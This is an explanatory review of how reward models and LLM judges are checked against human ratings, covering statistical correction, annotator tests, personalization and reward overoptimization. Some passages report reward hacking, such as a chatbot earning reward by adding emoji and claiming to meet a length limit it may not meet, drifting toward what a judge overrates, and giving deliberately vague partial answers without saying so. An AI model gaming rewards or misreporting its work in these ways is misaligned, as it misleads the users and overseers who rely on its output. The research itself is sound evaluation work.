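An evaluator should be independent of the reward, so it should not rely on the same model, training data or definitions. Training tends to produce behavior that the reward overrates, and an evaluator with the same errors will overrate it too. If training raises the reward's score by 10 points, 4 from better behavior and 6 from overrating, an evaluator with unrelated errors will show a gain of about 4 points. One that shares half of the reward's error will show 7.

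ROOT used Gemini 3.1 Pro for feedback during the search and a panel of three other models for the final ratings. The panel did not know which system had produced each video. The separation is incomplete because Google makes both Gemini and Gemma 4, one of the panel's models. Video-language models may also overlook the same faults. Most of the rival systems did not use video feedback, so this would probably raise ROOT's ratings more than theirs. The simulator measurements and human votes do not have this problem.

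Other studies keep the agents, judges and reference labels less separate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), all the agents and judges came from one model family, and a model produced 39 of the 54 reference labels for code quality after calibration against human experts. The paper acknowledges both weaknesses and recommends repeating its work with other model families.

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used the reward itself as one of several evaluators, so their results show how much difference independence makes. They trained language models to comment on short stories. Three reward models, which had learned from human ratings of 1,920 comments, scored each new comment on three qualities:

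- priority, or whether it addresses the story's biggest problem
- specificity, or whether it applies to this story in particular
- actionability, or whether following it would improve the story

The training reward was the average of the three scores. The team used the same reward models for the evaluation, along with a panel of three larger language-model judges and five people with writing or editing experience. Each person rated 600 comments.

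| Source of the comments | Priority, reward model (0 to 1) | Priority, people (1 to 5) | Average of the three reward models (0 to 1) | Overall quality, people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 3.61 | 0.80 | 3.19 |
| Gemma, untrained | 0.67 | 4.23 | 0.79 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, trained on all three qualities | 0.87 | 4.24 | 0.91 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, trained on actionability alone | 0.83 | 4.45 | 0.90 | 4.01 |

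Training on all three qualities raised the reward model's priority score from 0.67 to 0.87, averaged over three collections of stories, while the human rating rose only from 4.23 to 4.24. Anyone who saw only the reward model's score would have reported a large improvement that readers did not notice. The human rating had room to rise, since the version trained on actionability alone reached 4.45. The gain in actionability was clearer, with the human rating rising from 3.70 to 3.96.

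The reward models also scored the two trained versions about equally, although people clearly preferred the one trained on actionability alone. The language-model judges ranked all four sources in the same order as people did. But on individual comments, the reward models matched people slightly better (a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the judges). Stahl and colleagues take this higher correlation as support for using reward models in training. Their results also suggest that a score that works better as a training reward may not be better for evaluating the trained system, because a correlation over mixed comments does not show how a score behaves on a system trained on it.

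The judges were not fully independent either. They were larger versions of the models the team had trained, and language models sometimes favor text from their own family. Stahl and colleagues tested for this and found small effects in both directions, from 3.8 percentage points in favor of a judge's own family to 2.8 points against it. The judges and reward models may share other tendencies. If their scores were related only through the quality that people rated, the correlation between them should be about 0.16 (0.43 × 0.38), but it was 0.37. Inconsistency in the human ratings could explain part of the difference, but some of it may come from shared errors.

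### Checking a judge against human readers

When people cannot rate everything, researchers can check whether an automated evaluator agrees with human raters on a sample. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) checked two evaluators this way. Their system uses a questionnaire to identify a person's values, such as tradition, achievement or caring for others, and adapts advice to them. One language model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed 19 values, and another rated how logical the advice was.

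For logic, 52 people gave 549 ratings using the same instructions as the judge.

| Source of the advice | People (1 to 5) | Judge (1 to 5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4.10 | 3.97 | 0.13 |
| Prompt naming the relevant values | 4.04 | 3.88 | 0.16 |
| Same prompt plus extra training | 3.88 | 3.41 | 0.47 |

The judge ranked the three methods correctly but exaggerated how much personalization lowered ratings. Its ratings fell by 0.56 from the ordinary model to the trained one, while people's fell by 0.22. The judge was harsher on the trained model, and equal harshness toward both models would not have changed the difference between them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that it penalized advice for appealing to values such as power and achievement, even though it was instructed to ignore which values the advice favored.

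They also report that the judge agreed with people about twice as well as people agreed with each other, though both weighted kappas were low (0.21 and 0.10, respectively). When individual ratings are this inconsistent, a judge can outperform a typical person without being very accurate.

The value rater's scores correlated at 0.48 with those of 51 human readers. With personalization, the readers' ratings for the targeted values rose only slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, and their ratings for other values did not change. The readers compared only the ordinary model with the prompted one. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that agreement should be at least as good for their stronger methods, where the values are easier to see. The logic ratings give some reason to doubt this, because the logic judge differed from people most on the model with extra training.

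The study also uses the same classifier in the system and in its evaluation, a dependence that these checks could not fully remove. The classifier identifies which values a question raises, both when the system picks values to emphasize and when the evaluation picks values to score. If someone asks whether to sell a late parent's bicycle and the classifier overlooks tradition, the system will not emphasize tradition, and the evaluation will not penalize the omission.

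### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A sample of human ratings can also correct the judge's average score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which a judge has scored a large set of outputs and people have rated a small part of it. The judge's scores are biased, and there are too few human ratings to give a precise estimate on their own. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two.

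Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People rate a random 200 of them and pass 71%, while the judge passes 79% of the same 200. The judge is therefore about 8 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is

80% + (71% − 79%) = 72%

Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

√( p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n )

Here p is the judge's pass rate on all N outputs, n is the number that people rated, d is the share of those on which the judge and people differ, and b is the average difference between them. If they differ on 16% of the 200, the standard error is

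√( 0.80 × 0.20/10,000 + (0.16 − 0.08²)/200 ) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The human ratings alone would give √(0.71 × 0.29/200), or 3.2 points. The judge's score alone has a standard error of only 0.4 points, but it is 8 points too high.

Ten thousand verdicts from the judge therefore improve precision about as much as 60 more human ratings would. The gain is small because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from how far the judge differs from people, and only the 200 shared outputs provide evidence of that. Even with a million verdicts, the standard error would be about 2.8 points.

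A better judge helps much more. If the judge differed from people on only 4% of outputs, with equal numbers of mistakes in each direction, the standard error would fall to 1.5 points. Reaching that precision without the judge would take about 930 human ratings. But with the same 8-point bias, a judge that differed from people on more than about 21% of outputs would make the estimate less precise than the human ratings alone.

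A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it is less reliable. In the example, the best weight is about 0.65, so the estimate becomes

71% + 0.65 × (80% − 79%) = 71.6%

and the standard error falls to 2.6 points. When the judge has scored far more outputs than people have, the best possible standard error is the human-only figure multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. This puts the earlier correlations in perspective. At 0.48, the figure for the value rater, a judge could make 200 human ratings as informative as about 260. At 0.38, the figure for the story judges, it could make them as informative as about 234. For 200 ratings to do the work of 1,000, the correlation would have to be about 0.9.

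Another approach estimates the judge's two error rates. In the example, people passed 142 of the 200 outputs, and the judge passed 134 of these, or 94.4%. People failed the other 58, but the judge passed 24 of them, or 41.4%. If the true pass rate is t, the judge should pass a share of

0.944t + 0.414(1 − t)

Setting this equal to 0.80 gives t = 0.73, close to the other estimates. This method works even if the overall pass rate differs between the sample and the full set, provided the judge makes each type of mistake at the same rate in both. It becomes unreliable when a judge passes good and bad outputs at similar rates, because a small change in the judge's pass rate then causes a large change in the estimate.

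### What the correction assumes

The outputs that people rate must be representative of the full set. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose them at random, rather than picking only short or interesting-looking ones. Researchers can collect extra ratings for a rare type of output, but they then need to give each of those ratings less weight in the average.

Training changes what a model produces, so researchers need new human ratings for each trained system they want to compare. If Poole and Jahanbakhsh had collected human logic ratings only for the ordinary model, they could have used the gap of 0.13 between those ratings and the judge's to correct the judge's score for the model with extra training. That would have raised the score from 3.41 to 3.54, but people gave the model 3.88, so the correction would have removed little more than a quarter of the error.

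The standard errors above also assume 200 independent ratings, so they are too small if each person rated several outputs.

The correction also moves the judge's average toward the raters' opinion, including any mistake most of them make. If the raters are third parties, the corrected average estimates their approval rather than the user's.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average without showing which verdicts are wrong. In the example, the judge passed 24 outputs that people failed, and across all 10,000 there are probably more than a thousand like them. An agent trained on those verdicts would still be rewarded for bad behavior. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate model for each judge, task and quality to predict whether an individual score from the judge will be close to a human expert's. Developers could use such predictions to send doubtful cases to people, although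 the predictions also depend on new cases resembling those the experts scored.

### When can a judge replace a human rater?

Researchers would often like a judge to do all the rating after an initial check. A correlation of 0.48 does not settle whether this is acceptable, because human raters disagree with each other too. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with the people it would replace. Their test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

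1. Set aside one person's ratings.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or that person comes closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge does at least nearly as well as the person, within a margin that reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
4. Repeat for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

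Suppose the judge comes closer on 20 of 100 items, the person comes closer on 25, and they tie on 55. The judge does at least as well on 75% of items and the person on 80%, a difference of 5 points. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers. The standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points, so the difference is significantly smaller than the margin for experts but not the margin for skilled raters. The judge therefore passes only if the person is an expert. Experts get the larger margin because their time costs more, so a pass means that the judge is good enough for its price, not necessarily that it is as accurate as an expert.

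Calderon and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten sets of human ratings. For nine of the sets, at least one model passed the test with some form of prompting. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. Of the ten tasks, this one is closest to what a language-model reward does for a chatbot.

The test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is unusual in large collections of preferences. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item and measures how well they agree, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters. It then replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's and measures agreement again. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, disagreement rises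 by no more than a set limit, which is 10% by default. For example, if the human ratings have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 201 pairings of 18 models with 20 datasets, leaving out some combinations because not every model could process images, audio or video. The models, acting as judges, passed in 71 pairings with standard prompting and in 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed when rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasion.

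One dataset included correct answers, so the team could check whether the test accepts the right judges. It accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

Passing the test means little when human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement (alpha) fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below 0.2. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the judge and the human raters share.

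### When there is no single right rating

Low agreement among raters may mean that they were careless or the instructions were vague, but it can also mean that people want different things. Researchers usually check an automated judge by counting how often it matches a single "gold" label for each item. They make that label by combining several people's ratings, often by majority vote, which hides the disagreement among them.

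Suppose ten people judge whether a haggling agent was polite in each of a set of transcripts. All ten approve of half the transcripts, and six approve of each of the others. If the majority vote sets the gold label, an automated judge that always outputs "polite" matches every label. Its politeness rate is 100%, although people approved only 80% of the time on average.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) studies cases in which the item or the criteria are ambiguous or raters have principled reasons to disagree. It shows that using the usual checks in these cases can lead to choosing an LLM judge that performs as much as 34% worse than one chosen by methods that account for the disagreement.

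Tests of whether an automated judge can replace human raters can have the same problem. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks where raters choose a category, the best possible judge under their measure always gives the majority's answer. Such a judge would get a perfect score but be a poor source of rewards for people like those in Blair and colleagues' study, who each had their own idea of respectful behavior.

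Omar and colleagues offer two stricter versions of their test. The first fails a judge whose ratings are much more consistent than people's, since those ratings may hide real differences of opinion. The second tests the judge separately within each group of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed when the team pooled all raters. Only one, Gemma-3-12B, passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

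A personal wish is an extreme case because the group has only one member. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that uses a single expert as the standard. For a personal wish, that expert would be the user.

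## Do reward models and language-model judges rate chatbot answers as users do?

Chatbot developers need a score for every answer, including answers people disagree about. Suppose a bicycle seller asks a chatbot for an advertisement and gets two drafts, one brief and factual, the other playful. Although neither is wrong, a reward model or a language-model judge will score them, and training will push the chatbot toward whichever kind scores higher.

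### How the scores are produced

A reward model learns from pairs of answers and a record of which one a person chose. If the brief draft has a score of 1.5 and the playful one 0.5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that a person chooses the brief one as

1 / (1 + e^−(1.5 − 0.5)) = 0.73

Training compares this prediction with the person's actual choice and tries to reduce a loss, −ln(P), where P is the predicted chance of that choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the brief draft and 1.31 if they chose the playful one, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

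When many people judge the same pair, the scores settle where the predicted chance of each draft being chosen equals the share of people who chose it. If 60% choose the brief one, its score is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. The gap depends on how the vote split, not on how strongly people felt. It is 4.6 points if 99% of people slightly prefer one draft, but 0 if half love that draft and half hate it.

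A judge with a rubric needs no record of choices, because it scores each draft on written criteria such as "states the price" and "fits in 60 words". Anyone can read the criteria, but the judge may not follow them closely. Gehrmann cites research in which how detailed a judge's instructions were had little effect on its performance, which suggests that judges rely heavily on standards of quality learned in training.

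### When several answers are equally good

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges on requests with no single right answer. They selected 50 requests from a collection of real chatbot queries such as "Write a metaphor about time". For each request, annotators rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of answers. Each answer and each pair received 25 judgments, for a total of 31,250, whereas preference datasets often have about three per item. The annotators were third-party raters who had not written the requests.

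The team then scored the same answers with six reward models and two language-model judges. For each of the 500 pairs, they compared the difference between a model's two scores with the strength of people's preference. The table shows the correlations for four of the reward models.

| Reward model | All 500 pairs | 325 pairs that people most often called similar | 325 pairs on which people disagreed most |
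|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

GPT-4o, acting as a judge, had a correlation of 0.24 when its instructions asked about overall quality and 0.17 when they included a rubric for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Those criteria don't help much in choosing between two harmless metaphors. But the other judge, Prometheus, did better with the rubric.

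A much simpler score worked better than most of these. Jiang and colleagues used 56 ordinary language models to calculate how predictable each answer was, without instructing them to judge anything. The resulting scores had correlations of 0.31 to 0.46 with people's preferences. Only one of the six reward models reached that range.

The correlations fall sharply in the last two columns of the table, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are worse calibrated to people on such answers. Part of the drop would occur with any evaluator, because both subsets leave out the pairs with a clear winner. People's preferences therefore vary less within them, which lowers the correlation even if the model's errors stay the same size. If the spread of preferences halves, a correlation of 0.40 falls to about 0.21. Chance also matters more when opinion is close. On an evenly split pair, the share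 of 25 people who choose one answer has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

The low correlations across all 500 pairs are therefore stronger evidence than the drop. They also fit Jiang and colleagues' concern that when people like two answers equally, a reward model may still score one much higher, and the chatbot will learn to produce that kind. A more direct test would look at the size of the gap between the two scores. If people split evenly between two answers, a Bradley–Terry model should give them nearly equal scores, while a gap of 2 points would predict that 88% prefer the higher-scoring one. Gehrmann points out that benchmarks for reward models usually check only whether the best answer gets the highest score, not whether the gaps are the right size, even though some training methods use those gaps directly.

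Chatbots tend to give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models, and the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, the larger around "time is a river" and the smaller around "time is a weaver". Rewards that favor one of several equally good answers could contribute to the similarity, but so could similar training text, and the study does not establish the cause.

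### What users and reward models prefer in a refusal

Refusals are a harder case because the developer may not want the chatbot to give users what they ask for. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of responding to a request that could be innocent or harmful:

- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offers information on a safer, related topic
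- partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out usable details, without mentioning that it is doing so
- full compliance

The researchers assigned a motive to each request. For example, a participant who asked for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee table book or looking for material to turn into insults. GPT-4o had written all the responses in advance. The 480 participants, recruited online in the United States, each rated eight responses on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

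People reacted best to full compliance, even when they had been assigned a harmful motive. Among the refusals, they preferred partial compliance, which lowered positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did.

Zheng and colleagues then scored the five kinds of response with five reward models and a GPT-4o judge. Partial compliance often ranked last among the refusals, and several models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was harmful. On a separate set of 440 requests that looked harmful, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. A developer who switched reward models could therefore end up with a chatbot that refuses very different requests.

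The reward models seem to differ most from users when the motive is harmful. When a request looked harmless and the motive was good, they tended to favor full and partial compliance, much as people did. They moved toward direct and explained refusals once the prompt included a bad motive. A developer might want this, since a reward that always matched user satisfaction would teach the chatbot to help people who intend harm. Gehrmann argues that reward models in general often enforce a particular company's policies, including its rules on refusals, so a general benchmark may reveal little about whether they suit another company's product.

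It is also unclear whether the good ratings for partial compliance are warranted. These responses are deliberately vague and give no sign that anything has been left out. Participants read a single response and did not have to use it, so some may have been satisfied with an answer they would later have found inadequate, like the shoppers who rated a misleading chatbot highly until they saw what they had bought. Participants were also playing a role, and the researchers could not check how well they kept to it.

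### A vague criterion gives judges less to agree on

A common way to produce a chatbot reward is to ask a language model how satisfied the user would be, but two language models may give different answers. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, a small Llama model's ratings of expected satisfaction had a Kendall correlation of only 0.44 with Claude's. The correlation between GPT-4.1-mini and Claude was 0.75 on a more concrete question, namely how strongly a response encouraged harmful behavior or, in political conversations, took the user's side.

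The satisfaction prompt might specify only that the user wanted a drink and was looking for a justification. Users who fit that description might want different answers, such as cheerful permission or a thoughtful conversation that ends in permission.

A third comparison helps separate the effect of the vaguer question from that of the weaker Llama model. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude also scored how strongly a response discouraged the behavior or, for political questions, how neutral it was, and their scores had a correlation of 0.61. The wording of a criterion can therefore affect agreement even when the models stay the same. "Discourages" may be harder to score than "encourages" because the instructions counted suggesting an alternative as discouragement, and judges can differ on how much a mild suggestion should count.

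The study also reports that the two models' scores on the 10-point scale were within one point of each other for 82% of responses on encouragement, 16% on discouragement and 12% on satisfaction. Two scores picked at random would be that close 28% of the time, so on the last two questions one model must have scored consistently higher than the other. A constant difference would do little harm in training, because the algorithm in this study learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, but disagreement about which response is better does affect what the chatbot learns.

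The study's three authors checked only the concrete score against human ratings. They rated 150 responses themselves for harmful encouragement or political agreement, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge agreed with any two of them about as well as the third author did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 with the judge and 0.81 with the third author). They did not check whether real users would have given the same satisfaction scores.

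A statistical analysis of about 15,600 responses gives some idea of which features went with higher satisfaction scores. In conversations with a therapy chatbot, responses that asked questions tended to receive higher rewards, and those with cautious phrases such as "it's crucial" received lower ones. These features and the harm score together explained only 24% of the variation in reward, so most of what influenced the Llama model's ratings in those conversations remains unidentified.

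### The right choice for the wrong reasons

Pairwise accuracy measures whether a judge picks the answer people prefer, but not why the judge picks it. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined judges that write down their reasons before choosing.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements with a 100-character limit for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. A human expert preferred answer B, noting that answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, and that B did not mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. Three of the expert's four points appeared in o3's reasons, but none of o3-mini's reasons matched the expert's. It praised B's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length of either answer.

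To turn this comparison into a number, which they call rationale consistency, Wang and colleagues used four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits an expert's written explanation into separate points and drops vague ones. The team kept cases with three to seven points.
2. The judge lists five reasons in order of importance and picks an answer.
3. Another language model matches the judge's reasons to the expert's and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can count only once, so a broad remark can't match several points.
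4. A program adds up the match scores, divides the total by the number of expert points, and averages the result over all cases.

In the example, o3 scores 3/4, or 0.75, and o3-mini scores 0. Across the full test, the two models had similar pairwise accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The highest rationale consistency among the 19 models tested was only about 0.4.

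The reasons for a judge's choice affect which answers it will reward next. If a judge chooses B for its emoji and heading, a chatbot can earn high rewards by adding emoji and saying that it has kept to a limit, whether or not it has. Pairwise accuracy on existing answers will not reveal the problem if the better answers also have more emoji.

Training a judge only to pick the right answer can make its reasons worse. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The team then trained a second version with the reward

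reward = match with the expert's reasons × 1 if the choice is right, or 0 if it is wrong

This raised rationale consistency to 0.37 and almost eliminated one-sided praise. The second version also averaged 84.6% on two tests of whether judges pick the right answer, compared with 80.3% for the version trained on choices alone. The benefit was smaller on creative writing, where different annotators had supplied the reasons. Rationale consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25 there, though training on choices alone lowered it to 0.17.

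A score of 0.4 may look worse than it is, because two experts who prefer the same answer can give different reasons, and a judge gets no credit for a real flaw that the expert overlooked. A judge's written reasons also don't necessarily determine its choice. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge began to make choices that contradicted them. Wang and colleagues call right choices with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that hides its goals during training, and ordinary shortcuts can explain these results.

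### Specialized metrics as competitors

Gehrmann argues that developers of reward models have made too little use of older research on metrics for generated text, even though both fields face misleading patterns such as a preference for long or confident answers. Gehrmann looked at up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of their citations went to the other field. The count relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it could miss a metrics paper that used different terms, but the result was stable from year to year.

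Two small experiments tested whether this separation has a downside. One compared CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022, with two much larger language models. Each had to pick the translation that people had rated higher from pairs of similar quality. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
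| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

The old metric was the best for translations into Chinese and nearly the best for translations into German, but the worst for translations into English. It averaged 68% across all four rows, compared with 72% for each of the larger models. This supports a modest version of the argument, that a small, specialized metric belongs in the comparison because it can still beat a general model on part of a task. The benchmark had not included one.

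The other experiment used 7,793 summaries of news articles. People had judged whether the article supported each summary, and Gehrmann gave several language models the same instructions. A metric trained for this task correlated with the human judgments at 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the best language model. The metric had the advantage of training on the same collection of judgments, so it may have learned these annotators' habits. The best language models agreed with the human labels about 74% of the time, close to the 73% rate at which the raters agreed with each other.

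Two of the language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, much more often than either agreed with people. They therefore disagree with people in some of the same cases, even though different companies developed them. Neither would be a fully independent check on the other's rewards.

Gehrmann recommends testing new scoring methods on both fields' benchmarks but does not want the fields to merge. If everyone used the same few scores for training and evaluation, models could improve on those scores without getting better in other ways.

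### One score for many people

A Bradley–Terry reward model usually gives an answer the same score for every user. If 60% of people prefer a brief bicycle advertisement and 40% prefer a playful one, the brief one scores higher for everyone. A score that doesn't depend on the user can match at most 60% of these people's choices. A chatbot trained to maximize that score may then write brief advertisements for everyone, which makes the mismatch worse for the minority.

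*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that adapts to the individual user. The model takes three of the user's earlier choices between answers, along with any stated preferences, and writes a short description of what the user seems to want in the current situation. It turns this description into a weighted rubric, which it uses to score new answers. For one user who asked for music, the rubric gave 30 of 100 points to helpful, specific suggestions. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, the rubric added 15 points for openness to different philosophical views.

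P-GenRM can write several rubrics for the same user and average the scores to reduce the effect of a bad guess. It can also add scores based on the preferences of similar users. Zhang and colleagues tested these versions on recorded choices from two collections of real conversations, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The figures are pairwise accuracies for systems built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

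| Source of the score | Chatbot Arena (131 users) | PRISM (720 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Judge that sees the user's earlier choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Bradley–Terry model trained on many users' choices | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with 16 rubrics and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Showing a judge the user's earlier choices helped only a little. The Bradley–Terry model did much better without knowing who the user was, and it beat three earlier personalized methods, which scored between 56% and 59%. Users evidently want many of the same things from a chatbot. P-GenRM's basic version gained another 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. The Chatbot Arena gain is less certain than it looks, because the two scores being compared each have a standard error of about 2 points.

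Personalization also depends on having enough evidence about the user. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM's accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier choice per user and 64.6% with two, both below the Bradley–Terry model. It outperformed that model only with three choices. Similar users were a poor substitute for the user's own history. When P-GenRM relied only on eight similar users, its accuracy was 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM.

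Demographic information helped even less than stated wishes. In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, OpenAI's o3 matched 62.4% of users' choices when it had no information about them. Adding details such as age, education and religion raised this to 63.3%, while a description of how the user wanted the AI to behave raised it to 64.2%. These differences are small, but they suggest a developer would learn more by asking people what they want than by guessing from their background.

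The accuracy figures are based on choices people in both collections made between answers in their own conversations, which makes them better evidence about personal taste than ratings from outsiders. However, the figures may not represent chatbot users as a whole, because the benchmark data were filtered for difficult cases in which personal preferences seemed to matter. People also made their choices on reading the answers, before they had a chance to use them.

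Zhang and colleagues ran two further tests in which language models took the place of users. One used people's questions from an online forum. Six language models answered the questions, and three models, including two of those six, scored the answers against criteria drawn from what each person had written. P-GenRM's ranking of the six models had an average correlation of 0.638 with the ranking based on those scores, compared with 0.619 for a much larger Qwen model. The averages cover three topic areas, and with only six models to rank in each, P-GenRM's lead is equivalent to the smallest possible improvement in one area.

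The other test used P-GenRM as a training reward. The average rating for a small Llama model's personalized answers rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, above the 3.16 for a Llama model almost nine times its size that didn't get this training. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how well each answer suited the user, but the users never saw these answers. The 95% confidence intervals for the two models do not overlap, but they reflect variation between five runs of the evaluation, so they don't measure how often the users would have agreed with the judges.

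## Does the match survive training on the reward?

Researchers usually measure how well a reward agrees with people on answers that exist before training, but training changes the answers. It shifts the chatbot toward whatever the reward scores highest, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward overrates it. For Stahl and colleagues' story comments, for example, training raised the reward model's score for priority but barely changed the human ratings.

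Overoptimization means continuing to train on a proxy after higher proxy scores stop meaning better results for people. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the problem.

### Why errors collect among the highest scores

Suppose a chatbot writes many advertisements for the bicycle. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score equals the true quality plus an unrelated error that also has a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a normal distribution and the error averages zero, then

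expected quality = average + (score − average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The fraction is 1/2 here, so an advertisement that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. The errors cancel out across all the advertisements but tend to be positive among the top scorers, because a positive error helps an advertisement reach the top.

Ordinary noise in the reward makes the improvement smaller than the score suggests, but quality still rises with the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that quality eventually fell, which such noise cannot explain. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length when answers are already far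 too long. A chatbot trained on a language-model judge's scores can likewise drift toward whatever that judge overrates.

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, produced this effect on purpose by training chatbots on a reward for length alone. They used a large reward model's scores as a substitute for human judgment. Those scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell for the rest of the run, while the length reward kept rising. An earlier study had found that rewarding length worked well, and Kim and Seo suspect this was because its training runs lasted at most 400 steps.

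They then built a better reward from equally simple parts. For open-ended questions, it multiplied length by scores for avoiding repetition and for relevance to the question. For questions with a fixed answer, such as how many films are in a series, it replaced length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer. With this reward, the stand-in's scores rose throughout training. Relevance alone did not work, so the improvement came from combining features that limited one another.

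### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues wanted to track answer quality throughout optimization, but collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its scores the gold reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its choices. They optimized a chatbot against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

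They optimized using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

To measure how far optimization had moved the chatbot from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

d = the sum over all answers y of p(y) × ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original chatbot gives answer y, and p(y) is the probability after optimization. If nothing changes, d is 0. Suppose the chatbot starts by writing brief and playful advertisements equally often and ends by writing brief ones 72% of the time, with no other change. Then

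d = 0.72 × ln(0.72/0.50) + 0.28 × ln(0.28/0.50) = 0.10

For best-of-n sampling, d is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the better of two answers gives 0.19, the best of 16 gives 1.84, and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

Two formulas fitted the gold reward's gain over the original chatbot:

- best-of-n sampling: gain = α√d − βd
- reinforcement learning: gain = √d × (α − β ln √d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downward. For instance, if α were 1 and β were 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d is 6.25 and return to zero when d reaches 25. Gao and colleagues proposed that formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

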